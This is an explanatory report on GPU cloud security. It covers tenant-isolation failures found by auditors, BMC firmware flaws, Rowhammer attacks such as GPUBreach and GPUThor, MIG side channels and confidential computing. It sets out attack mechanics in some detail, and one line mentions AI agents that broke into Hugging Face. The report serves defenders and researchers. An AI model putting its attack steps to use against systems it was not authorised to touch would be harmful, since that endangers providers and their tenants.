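The testers gained more access in the other case, because they could run code as well as read data. The Kubernetes control plane decides which containers should run on which servers, called nodes. On each node, a program called the kubelet carries out those decisions. It can start containers, read their logs and run commands inside them, so anyone who can send it instructions has extensive control over the containers on that node.

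A provider can build a separate Kubernetes cluster for each tenant or divide one cluster among many. The open-source program vCluster supports the second approach by giving each tenant what looks like a private control plane. In its Shared Nodes mode, different tenants' containers can still run on the same servers, while its Private Nodes mode gives each tenant its own servers.

One provider in the audit used Shared Nodes. Using their own customer account, Nanos and colleagues could see other tenants' workspace names, server labels and hardware details. They concluded that the provider was moving machines between tenants without reinstalling them, and looked for more serious problems.

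They soon found that the cluster's software, including the program that managed GPUs for all the tenants, was more than two years out of date. The provider had also misconfigured the rule that blocks network traffic unless someone has allowed it. The kubelet on every node had an address reachable from the public internet.

Together, these faults offered three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its containers. The testers built an attack using one of them in an afternoon. To avoid harming a real customer, they had the provider set up a second account for them and ran code in it from the first. The well-known inference company whose prompts were at risk was a tenant on the same infrastructure. The provider fixed the cluster after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

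The maker of vCluster does not dispute these findings, but it blames the provider. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) points out that the program's documentation recommends Private Nodes wherever tenants need strong separation. It explains that Shared Nodes separates the tenants' control planes but does not fully separate their containers or networks. The company designed Shared Nodes in 2021 for large businesses whose departments share a cluster, and considers it unsuitable for a cloud that sells to the public.

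This is a fair defence of the software, but vCluster sells a product that automates the setup of private nodes, and its article recommends that product.

The provider may not have had the option of Private Nodes when it installed vCluster. That mode became generally available only in August 2025, and if the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, the provider installed it before then. It could still have built separate clusters, or upgraded later. CoreWeave also once used Shared Nodes, in an older service called CoreWeave Classic, and then spent years building its own Kubernetes service to replace it.

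### Remote access or poor configuration?

Poor configuration is the simplest explanation for both audit cases. The Kubernetes provider mainly needed to upgrade and follow vCluster's recommendations, which cover tenant separation and do not call for ending remote access. vCluster describes the faults in its own case as completely ordinary, and the testers needed no secret knowledge to find them.

But the testers started as customers with a legitimate account, and in the dashboard case they needed nothing else. On a company's private network, most of the people who could reach a badly configured dashboard would be employees. At a cloud provider, strangers can get the same access by becoming customers, so the provider's configuration has to protect against people who are already inside the network. A badly configured dashboard is therefore more dangerous at a GPU cloud than in a private data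 centre, even if the provider hides its management systems from the public internet.

Perfect configuration would not have prevented every breach either. The Railway intruder exploited software flaws, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But configuration can limit who is able to reach a flaw. In October 2026, Markovic (2026) reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* a flaw in DCGM Exporter, the Nvidia program that supplies GPU measurements to monitoring systems. An attacker could crash it without logging in, which would leave staff unable to see failing or misused GPUs. Hundreds of GPU servers had this program exposed. If operators had kept it on a closed network, outsiders could not have reached the flaw.

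A system's design determines how much a single mistake can expose. Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if one mistake immediately exposes one tenant's data to another. vCluster warns that "no boundary survives misconfiguration", which is true of any single barrier, but a provider with several independent barriers can make one mistake without exposing its customers. The dashboard had only one barrier, a key that someone had set up by hand, and someone was probably going to get such a key wrong eventually.

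Some tenants protect themselves by limiting the provider's access. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI labs rent whole bare-metal clusters and generally let the provider's staff look at their systems but not change them. This makes a stolen provider key much less useful to an attacker. But the lab has to do more of the maintenance itself, which a small company renting a single GPU probably cannot do. Small tenants depend almost entirely on how carefully the provider has divided up its own keys.

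## Management computers inside the server

A provider's staff do much of their remote work through the BMC, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard. It lets them recover a server whose operating system has crashed. An attacker who takes over a BMC gets the same abilities, and security tools on the server cannot detect the attacker using them.

### What a BMC can do to its server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and it usually runs its own copy of Linux. In the conference talk *Lights Out*, Moore (2026), co-founder of the security company runZero, explains that the BMC runs on standby power. It starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down, stopping only when the power supply is cut.

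With one BMC login, an administrator can control the server's power and firmware and use its screen, keyboard and mouse remotely. The administrator can also start the server from a disk image that the BMC presents as a USB drive.

An attacker can also use these repair tools to get into the operating system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. The researchers wrote working exploits for nine of them. After taking over a BMC, they used its remote keyboard to change how the server started and reached a command line in the operating system without a password.

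Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unapproved software from loading at startup, was off on that machine. The researchers confirmed that the BMC could have turned it off anyway by writing to the chip that holds the server's startup settings. Nvidia has a direct interest in these results because its AI servers, such as the DGX H100, also rely on BMCs.

Antivirus and similar tools run on the server's main processor, under its operating system. They cannot scan the BMC's code, which runs on a different processor. A provider can still watch the traffic on its management network and collect the BMCs' logs. *A Historic First*, an article by the firmware security company Eclypsium, therefore goes too far in arguing that network monitoring cannot detect a compromised BMC either. Eclypsium recommends checking the logs for new accounts, but an intruder who controls the BMC may be able to alter them.

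### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators' programs connect to BMCs through two standard interfaces. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) is more than 20 years old. Redfish is newer and works over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. Most BMCs also have a web login page. These interfaces often share accounts, according to Plumb (2026) in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*. A password stolen through IPMI may therefore also work on the others.

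IPMI's login procedure has a weakness that researchers have known about since 2013 (CVE-2013-4786). When someone asks to log in, the BMC replies with a code computed from the account's password before they have proved that they know it. An attacker can then guess passwords on their own computers and check each guess against the code. The BMC receives one request and records no failed logins, so it doesn't lock the account. Moore points out that the IPMI standard requires this exchange. Operators can turn IPMI off on some machines, but a manufacturer cannot patch the weakness without departing from the standard.

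Researchers at Lava, a data-centre security company, found 36,872 BMCs answering from the public internet, and 24,650 of them returned a password hash before login, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). About a third of the hashes looked crackable with public word lists or known factory password patterns. BTW Media cautions that the scan counted internet addresses on a single day, May 6, and not servers or customers. Some may also have been decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. In Moore's broader scan, 22 percent of the devices that answered looked like decoys.

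Two of the addresses that Lava tested belonged to an American provider of bare GPU servers that allows outsiders to test its systems. Supermicro, which made the boards, gives each new server a factory password of ten capital letters. There are 26<sup>10</sup>, or about 141 trillion, such passwords, and eight GPUs could try them all in roughly an hour. The researchers recovered both passwords but did not log in, and the provider fixed the problem after they reported it. An attacker with those passwords could have controlled both servers without using the tenants' login system.

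### One supplier's flaw in several brands

The best-known BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Software on a server can talk to that server's BMC through Redfish's host interface, and MegaRAC could accept requests made this way without a password. The firmware decided whether a request came from the server by checking an address written in the request itself. An outsider could write the expected address in a request, and the BMC would treat it as coming from trusted software on its own server.

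Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. It used the flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight GPUs. With such an account, an attacker could install malware, destroy components by setting the wrong voltage, or restart a server endlessly. Eclypsium scored the flaw 10.0 for BMCs exposed to the internet.

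AMI sells MegaRAC to server manufacturers, which build it into products under their own brands. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on HPE hardware and in Asus firmware running in an emulator. It also found the same code in an ASRock Rack device but did not run it. It estimates that AMI's flaws affect more than a dozen manufacturers. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists several NetApp products. A provider that bought servers from two of these brands could therefore have the same flaw in both.

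AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5, but each manufacturer then had to build the fix into its own update. Providers had to take every affected server out of service to install that update. Patching may not remove the problem permanently. AMI had already repaired a very similar login bypass in 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or from a later change.

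Two internet scans estimated how many devices outsiders could reach. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 at the time of disclosure. Almost four months later, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices that appeared to run MegaRAC. Censys, an internet-scanning company, identified them by their security certificates and could not tell which version they ran, so some may already have had the fix. The two companies used different search methods, so the higher number does not show that exposure grew. Neither scan could detect BMCs on closed networks, where a careful provider would keep most of its machines.

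### Known attacks on BMCs

Eclypsium knew of no attacks using CVE-2024-54085 when it published its findings. On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it. Eclypsium says CISA checks the threat reports it receives before listing a flaw, so the listing is good evidence that someone exploited this one. The listing does not identify the attackers or victims, and no GPU provider is publicly known to be a victim.

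This was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue, but criminals had attacked BMCs long before. Moore dates their use in the JungleSec ransomware attacks to 2018. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware that had infected the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 BMC since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. During its 2026 scan, Lava found an iLO 4 login page with a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin. Someone had certainly changed the page, but Lava could not confirm that any data on the server was encrypted.

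### New flaws in 2026

Moore and his colleagues made heavy use of AI models to take apart 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. In August 2026 they reported 123 confirmed flaws, of which they rated nine critical and 14 high. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, let an attacker become administrator without one. According to Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, most were still unpatched when Moore presented them, and some of the affected devices had a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login with no password.

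Several of the flaws are in OpenBMC, free BMC software that manufacturers adapt for their own machines. Moore names Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and hyperscalers among its users. On September 15, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero article with the same title as Moore's talk, disclosed critical login bypasses in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. OpenBMC may therefore be replacing dependence on AMI with dependence on another shared code base, though outsiders can at least inspect its code.

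CoreWeave's security testers found another of the year's flaws, in Supermicro's BMC firmware. Lutra Security's *Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability* (2026) identifies it as CVE-2026-3820, with a severity score of 7.2. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists 23 affected motherboards and says the company knows of no malicious use.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC to exploit the flaw. Those rights already let him control the server, but the flaw also lets him run his own code on the BMC, which Supermicro warns could compromise the BMC permanently. Changing a stolen password would not undo that damage.

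Newer GPU systems have more than one management computer. Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have a separate controller for the GPU board. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw that could let someone with administrator access to the BMC take over that controller too.

### Firmware that survives a change of tenant

Erasing a returned server's disks and reinstalling its operating system does not change the BMC, which stores its firmware and accounts on a separate chip.

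In 2019 Eclypsium ran an experiment called Cloudborne to test whether one tenant's changes to that chip could remain for the next tenant. According to Threatpost, the researchers rented a bare server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a small change to its BMC firmware in place of real malware, and returned it. When they rented the same machine from a different account, the change was still there.

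John Loucaides, a vice president at Eclypsium, told the trade publication Data Center Knowledge that IBM had not been careful about wiping firmware between customers. The article, carried by ITPro Today, also describes firmware neglect as a problem across almost the whole industry. The experiment tested only SoftLayer, so it does not show how many other providers had the problem. It also provides no evidence that a criminal ever used the method.

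Newer BMCs check a digital signature before they install firmware, which should block a crude version of the attack, but these checks have had flaws. In 2025, researchers from the security company Binarly got around an earlier patch and could again install malicious firmware on Supermicro BMCs, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* lists two more flaws in Supermicro's signature checks.

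Even reinstalling the firmware may not remove an intruder, because the provider normally has to do it through the BMC. The iLOBleed malware simulated the upgrade and remained installed. To be certain the intruder is gone, a provider has to check or rewrite the firmware chip by a route the BMC does not control.

### A network card that trusts the tenant

DPUs can carry changes from one tenant to the next in the same way. Many providers run their firewall and network separation on Nvidia's BlueField DPU to keep the rules out of the tenant's reach.

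By default, however, BlueField trusts the server's administrator. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls this standard DPU mode "host-trusted" and describes a zero-trust mode as the alternative. In the default mode, the administrator can use a private link between the server and the DPU's processor to restart the DPU and install a new operating system on it. This is convenient in a company's own data centre, where the administrator is an employee, but in a bare-server rental the administrator is the tenant, whom the DPU is supposed to restrict.

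Nanos and colleagues looked for this link in their audit of GPU clouds and found it open on at least one server after checking only a handful of providers. They do not report changing anything on the DPU. A handful of providers is too few to estimate how common the mistake is.

A malicious tenant with such a link could weaken the rules that isolate the server from other tenants' networks. The tenant could also leave altered software on the DPU for the server's next tenant, since reinstalling the server does not reinstall its DPU. Nanos and colleagues recommend closing the link and also rewriting the DPU's operating system and firmware between tenants.

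### Does an isolated management network solve the problem?

Flaws in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can matter even if the provider keeps its BMCs on a closed management network, as almost every security guide advises.

Isolating BMCs on closed networks stops many attacks and gives the provider time to patch. Strangers could not have collected password codes from Lava's 24,650 addresses, or sent requests to the MegaRAC devices that Censys counted, if those BMCs had been isolated. Cloudflare, which operates data centres around the world, keeps its management networks closed to outsiders, but it still checked its BMC firmware for known flaws and updated the vulnerable versions it found.

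A BMC network that looks isolated may not be, because on many servers the BMC can share a network port with the server. Kerner explains that if the BMC's settings reset, it may automatically request an address on whatever network that port is connected to. Some providers in the SemiAnalysis audit had also left their BMC networks open to tenants.

Properly isolating the network does not remove the connections inside the server. The operating system can send commands to the BMC over an internal channel. On OpenBMC, the server's administrator has full rights over this channel without a BMC password, and can add a BMC account or change an existing password. Attackers could also exploit CVE-2024-54085 from inside the server. Some providers disable the internal channel on bare servers, and Moore recommends doing so.

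This matters most when a provider rents out bare servers, because the tenant starts out as administrator and doesn't have to break out of a container or virtual machine first. CVE-2024-54085 is therefore more dangerous on these servers than its exposure to the internet suggests. The danger is lower for a provider that gives tenants only virtual machines.

The provider's software can give attackers another path to the BMCs, since it must reach them to prepare servers for new tenants. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program that does this work. A user with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic could make Ironic send IPMI commands of the user's choice to that server's BMC. Ironic would send them over the management network, so closing that network to outsiders would not have stopped such an attack.

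Isolation also does little to protect BMCs from one another if they all share one management network. An intruder who controls one can attack the rest from inside, and Eclypsium warns that the intruder could make every server on that network restart repeatedly. Reused passwords would make such attacks easier. Even a single compromised BMC could expose or disrupt every customer on a shared server, as Lava's researchers point out in Techzine.

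Moore's measurements suggest that many operators rely too heavily on their outer network defences. On the internal networks of runZero's customers, 47 percent of the management devices gave out a password code, compared with 19 percent of those on the internet. Decoys lower the internet figure, and these customers are ordinary companies, not a sample of GPU clouds. Moore advises giving each BMC its own small network where possible, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot reach the others.

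## What separates tenants on shared machines

Tenants, like BMCs, are safer the less they share, because fewer flaws can then give one tenant access to another's work. Every barrier providers use still leaves tenants sharing something.

| Barrier | What two tenants still share |
|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, driver and container toolkit, and sometimes one GPU |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the physical server and the network |
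| Hardware partition of a GPU (MIG) | One GPU, including some of its control circuits, and sometimes its driver |
| Whole server | The network, storage systems and management plane |
| InfiniBand partition | The switches, the cables and the subnet manager |

When a barrier fails, the attacker may learn something about another tenant, such as the name of a server or a secret key, or may be able to change that tenant's data or programs. An attacker who gains full control of the machine can run any command as its administrator, and can read and change whatever the tenants keep there unencrypted.

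### Containers and virtual machines

Tenants in containers share the most software. At several providers, Nanos and colleagues used an old flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit to escape their container and gain administrator access to the machine it ran on. That machine was itself a virtual machine, so a barrier would still have separated them from any tenant in another virtual machine on the same server. They did not try to break through it.

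The testers concluded that platforms relying only on containers are much less secure than those that put every container inside a virtual machine. They also criticise, less strongly, providers that rely only on virtual machines, because a single hypervisor flaw could then expose another tenant. Their article's summary mentions breakouts from virtual machines as well as containers, but the article describes no attack on a hypervisor, so it is weak evidence that virtual machines have failed to separate tenants.

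A virtual machine gives the clearest separation when it has a whole GPU to itself. But many jobs need only part of a GPU, so a provider can earn more from an expensive chip by splitting it among tenants. In time-sharing, programs take turns on the GPU, while Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several users' programs on it at once. With either method, data from different tenants can be in the same memory chips at the same time.

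### How bit flips open a shared GPU's memory

A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the GPU looks up in a page table to find the data's physical location in memory. The driver gives each program its own page table, with entries only for memory that the program may use. An attacker who could edit those entries could reach any other program's data. Nvidia GPUs keep the page tables in the same memory as the data, which exposes them to an electrical weakness called Rowhammer.

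A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Opening one row to read it drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The chip regularly renews the charge, every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation GPUs. A program that opens the same row often enough between renewals can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even if that row holds another tenant's data.

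Researchers have attacked ordinary computer memory in this way for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto applied the method to Nvidia GPUs in *GPUHammer* (2025). They found eight bits that flipped across the four memory banks, or sections, they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. They used such flips to alter a victim's data and make AI models less accurate, but the attacker could not read anything or choose what to change.

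The same laboratory's next attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), went much further by aiming the flips at page tables. The attacker needs only permission to run a program on the GPU. That program first searches the memory for bits that flip easily. The researchers found 34 such bits in six banks of an A6000, nine of them in a useful position. The search took about three hours for each useful bit.

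Next, the program fills and frees memory in a pattern that makes the driver place one of the program's own page tables over a weak bit. It then hammers the neighbouring rows to flip the bit, which changes where a page-table entry points. The program repeats this until the entry points to memory it controls, then gets the driver to place another of its page tables there. It can now edit that second table like ordinary data and point its entries at any part of the GPU's memory. Once the researchers had found a suitable weak bit, the attack took 17 seconds on average.

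The researchers used this access to read and alter other programs' memory. They stole the weights of a language model from a running inference server. They also recovered a complete secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in the GPU's memory for less than a thousandth of a second. Changing one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent. The researchers call this attack stealthy. Its cause is hard to detect, but a model's owner would surely notice that almost every answer was wrong.

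The last step took the attacker from the GPU to the host. The card and its driver exchange messages in a part of the server's main memory, and hardware called the IOMMU normally limits the card to that part. The driver did not check the messages properly. The researchers forged one that made the driver overwrite kernel memory, which gave them administrator control of the whole server. They found dozens of other places where the driver used unchecked values from the card. Nvidia could fix those in software, but not the memory cells.

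GPUBreach works only if error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC is extra data that lets the memory system notice and repair flipped bits. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on makes a rented card slightly worse, because ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can slow the card by up to 10 percent.

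The danger of an attack on the GPU driver also depends on the kind of rental. If a tenant's virtual machine has a whole GPU and runs the driver itself, taking over the driver would presumably give the tenant only the administrator rights it already has. The attack is far more dangerous when tenants in containers share a host or a GPU.

### Later attacks with error correction on

Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. It stopped every published attack until August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame it in *GPUThor* by producing far more bit flips. On an A6000, they counted 114,488 flips per gigabyte, about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer had produced on the same model.

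Memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and recharges their neighbours. Attackers divert it by reading decoy rows, and earlier GPU attacks read the decoys as often as the attack rows. Attempts to read the attack rows more often failed because the GPU merges repeated requests. The new method avoids this merging and opens the attack rows up to 6.6 times as often.

With so many flips, some fall close together. ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. When it detects two, the driver stops every program on the GPU, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker can use the damaged page table. Three flips in a block can look like one. The card then flips a fourth bit that was correct and lets the programs continue with corrupted data.

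On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers gained administrator access to the host by both routes. The two-flip route required the IOMMU to be off, which they describe as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The three-flip route worked with the IOMMU on, but they found only one suitable error in the four banks they searched. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. They also assumed that no other tenant was using the card, which makes the placement of page tables easier to predict. Nobody has yet shown how well the attack works on a busy, shared GPU with ECC on.

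Crashing the card is easier. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped all programs and required a reset. The researchers estimate that such an attack could keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After 18 hours of hammering, their card reported itself as defective and became eligible for replacement.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works with ECC on for four models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. With ECC off, the takeover took about a minute on all four, including the search for weak bits. The attack has therefore worked on commercially rented hardware, though the researchers attacked only their own virtual machines.

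Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, Nvidia recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, using data-centre products where more assurance is needed, and reviewing who shares each GPU. Nvidia believes a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host, though the route with three bit flips is a rare counterexample. OSG warns that a driver update alone cannot fully solve this kind of hardware problem.

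The GPUs used to train large AI models mostly have a different type of memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no published attack has flipped bits in it on a GPU. *GPUHammer* produced no flips on an A100, and *GPUThor* produced none on an A30. *GPUThor* also failed on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM. These chips may resist Rowhammer, or they may have a different built-in defence that takes a different pattern of reads to bypass. *GPUThor* notes that the A100 corrects errors in much the same way as the A6000, so its error correction would not stop an attacker who flipped three bits together. For now, the danger is well established for some workstation cards but unproven for the chips in most large clusters.

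### Hardware partitions and the PAGE404 leak

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into partitions, each with its own share of the computing units and memory. It is a stronger barrier than time-sharing or MPS because the hardware enforces the division. GPUBreach lists the effect of its attack on MIG as unknown.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between MIG partitions on the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm processor with a fast link. The GPU can use the processor's memory as well as its own. After the GPU has read a piece of the processor's memory 256 times, the system moves that piece to the GPU's memory, where the GPU can read it faster.

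The GPU keeps 256 counters to decide what data to move, and all the MIG partitions share these counters. If one tenant reads many different pieces of memory, the GPU discards another tenant's counts. The second tenant's data then stays where it is longer than expected, and its programs can detect this by timing their reads.

Two programs in separate partitions can use this effect to communicate. The sender pushes out the receiver's counts to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The receiver then checks whether its data has moved. This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 percent error rate. The researchers built a second channel using the driver, which moves data for all tenants in turn, so work for one tenant delays work for another. That channel carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4 percent error rate.

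These speeds require a cooperating program inside the victim's partition. An attacker would first have to get malicious code in there, perhaps hidden in a downloaded library, and would then use the channel to get data out unnoticed. At 8,500 bits per second, sending a 256-bit secret key would take a fraction of a second, but sending the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take more than four years.

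An attacker can learn less about a tenant who does not cooperate. By measuring delays in the driver, a spy program could usually identify which of several language models a neighbour was running. It also estimated how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model was processing, with a mean error of 4.6, but it did not recover the words themselves. The program could also detect something about a tenant's work on the ordinary processor when that tenant was not using the GPU.

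Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack works even if the victim and attacker do not share a physical NVLink connection, and that tenants on systems with several GH200s can still disturb one another through the driver.

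Nvidia is right that this leak is coarse, since a prompt's length reveals much less than its text. Nvidia's point about NVLink does not address the shared counters, which are in the GPU. The finding is a reason not to treat MIG as complete separation, but PAGE404 gave attackers no way to change a neighbour's data or take over its partition.

Nvidia's software for giving each user a virtual GPU with a separate driver does not support Arm processors, which the GH200 uses. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, a MIG partition inside a container is therefore the strictest way to share the chip. A tenant who wants better separation has to rent the whole chip.

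### Whole servers and the network between them

A tenant with a whole server shares no kernel, hypervisor or GPU with anyone else while using it, but its traffic still crosses a network that other tenants use. On an InfiniBand network, partition keys are supposed to keep tenants' traffic apart, and other keys protect the network's controls. The management key stops an ordinary server from changing the settings of network devices, and the subnet administration key protects the central records of what is connected.

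Nanos and colleagues found errors in these keys at two providers. The first provider had given the testers' cluster its own partition but left the default partition active, and it had misconfigured the subnet administration key. From their own servers, the testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints, whose names revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions. They stopped there and told the provider how to correct the errors.

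The second provider had correctly put the testers' four servers in their own partition, but had also made them full members of the default partition, to which every server belonged. The testers could find 80 servers on the network, yet a basic connection test between their own four failed. The provider had set no management key.

Both cases exposed names and the layout of the network, but the testers did not report reading anyone's data. To read another server's memory directly, an intruder would normally also need a key for that area of memory. The missing management key was potentially more serious than the exposed list of names, because a management key stops a hostile tenant from reconfiguring the network.

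The audit also found that some providers had not separated tenants on their ordinary networks, and that some storage servers did not properly check who was allowed to open each volume. Renting a whole server would not have protected a tenant from these mistakes.

### Protection from the host itself

All the barriers so far depend on the host. Anyone who controls the host can normally read everything in its memory, whether they are the provider's staff, a thief with a staff password or a tenant who has escaped from a container. Confidential computing is meant to keep a tenant's work secret even from the host.

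*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's version of confidential computing, which first appeared in the Hopper generation of GPUs. It works only with a virtual machine protected by a processor feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. Data travelling between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted.

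The GPU cannot calculate with encrypted data, so the code and data are unencrypted in its memory while it works. The GPU protects them there by blocking outside access. Before sending anything, the tenant can ask the GPU for an attestation, a signed report that it is a genuine Nvidia chip in the correct mode. The signature depends on a secret that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture.

The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, its hypervisor and even the BMC. If it works as intended, such an attacker can still stop the tenant's job but cannot read or secretly alter it. The design does not protect against the most advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its memory.

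The protected virtual machine is a weak point because it holds the data before the GPU receives it and controls the GPU's settings. Researchers have found several flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections, and providers have to fix them with firmware updates. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine has access to everything, so confidential computing does not help a tenant whose SSH key is stolen.

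Outsiders have trouble checking the GPU's side. Nvidia has published some of the driver code, but most of the parts specific to confidential computing are closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out how these parts work from the driver's messages, public talks and Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its configuration let them use confidential computing with only one at a time. This would be a severe limit for anyone training a large model, though Nvidia has since developed support for several GPUs.

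Alpay and Alpay (2026) note in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented accelerators, especially consumer and workstation cards from marketplaces, give tenants no access to the manufacturer's attestation. As a partial substitute, they measure tiny differences in how quickly parts of a GPU reach its memory. The pattern can show whether a tenant still has the same physical chip and whether it is the type the provider promised, but the method does not keep the tenant's data secret.

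The known Rowhammer attacks on GPUs were on the A6000, which belongs to an older generation that lacks Nvidia's confidential computing. Nobody has publicly flipped bits on the Hopper GPUs that have it, so whether confidential computing would stop such an attack is an open question.

### Which barriers have failed in practice

Containers have the worst record of keeping tenants apart. Testers escaped from them on machines that providers were renting out and gained full control of the underlying system. InfiniBand partitions have also failed at real providers, but they leaked only names.

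MIG has failed only in research, where it leaked small amounts of information. Researchers have used Rowhammer to take full control, including on rented cards with error correction off. With error correction on, the takeover has worked on one workstation model in a laboratory. No Rowhammer attack on a real customer is publicly known, nor is any theft from a GPU cloud using methods from confidential computing research.

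This record partly reflects what people have looked for. The SemiAnalysis testers checked for known flaws but did not hammer anyone's memory, and a provider that does not monitor memory errors could miss such an attack. But an attacker has little reason to spend four days preparing to defeat error correction if an outdated container toolkit gives the same control immediately. It is therefore most useful for a small tenant to find out whether its container runs inside a virtual machine and whether anyone else is using the same GPU.

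## Why a shared component makes failures coincide

An outdated container toolkit at one provider endangers that provider's tenants. But the makers of container toolkits, drivers, BMC firmware and cluster software each ship the same product to many providers. A serious mistake in one of these products is a shared flaw that every provider running the affected version has at the same time, even competitors on different continents.

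### Five ways a problem can reach many sites

People often warn that such a flaw could "spread quickly", which can mean five different things.

| What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Shipped flaw:** a supplier delivers a product with a mistake in it to many sites | The same product at each site |
| **Reused exploit:** an attacker uses one working exploit against site after site | The same flaw at each site, and a way for the attacker to reach it |
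| **Worm:** a program copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it | The same flaw, and a network path from infected machines to new ones |
| **Shared access:** an intruder moves between sites with stolen credentials or over a joint network | A credential or network link that works at both sites, but no common flaw |
| **Harmful update:** a supplier, or someone who has broken into it, sends out a bad new version | The same supplier, and sites that install its updates |

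Only a worm always needs a network path between the sites, while shared access needs either a path or a common credential. A provider that cut its network off from every other provider would stop worms from reaching it over those connections. It would still receive any flaw shipped in its new servers, and an attacker could still open an account and bring in an exploit.

A flaw in a shipped product does no harm until someone exploits it. AMI's MegaRAC login bypass was in several brands of server before anyone was known to have exploited it. The intruder who stole Uber's licence data used shared access, logging in with Fireworks' credentials without needing a flaw in Uber's software. The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace resembled a harmful update on a small scale.

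### One flaw among 20 providers

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each of 20 providers has a 5 percent chance of running software with a serious flaw in some layer, such as the container toolkit. The providers might each use an independently written toolkit, or they might all use the same one.

The expected number of affected providers is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in both cases. With independent toolkits, the chance that nobody has a flaw is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one provider has one is 64 percent. The chance that exactly *k* providers have one is

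C(20, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>20 − *k*</sup>

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* providers out of 20. Adding this up for 10 or more providers gives about 1 in 100 million. With a single shared toolkit, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 have the flaw and a 95 percent chance that none does.

The market could also divide evenly between a few products:

| Products in use | Expected number affected | At least one affected | At least half affected | All 20 affected |
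|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, one per provider | 1 | 64% | About 1 in 100 million | Practically zero |
| 4, with five providers each | 1 | 19% | 1.4% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 2, with ten providers each | 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 1 in 400 |
| 1, shared by all | 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

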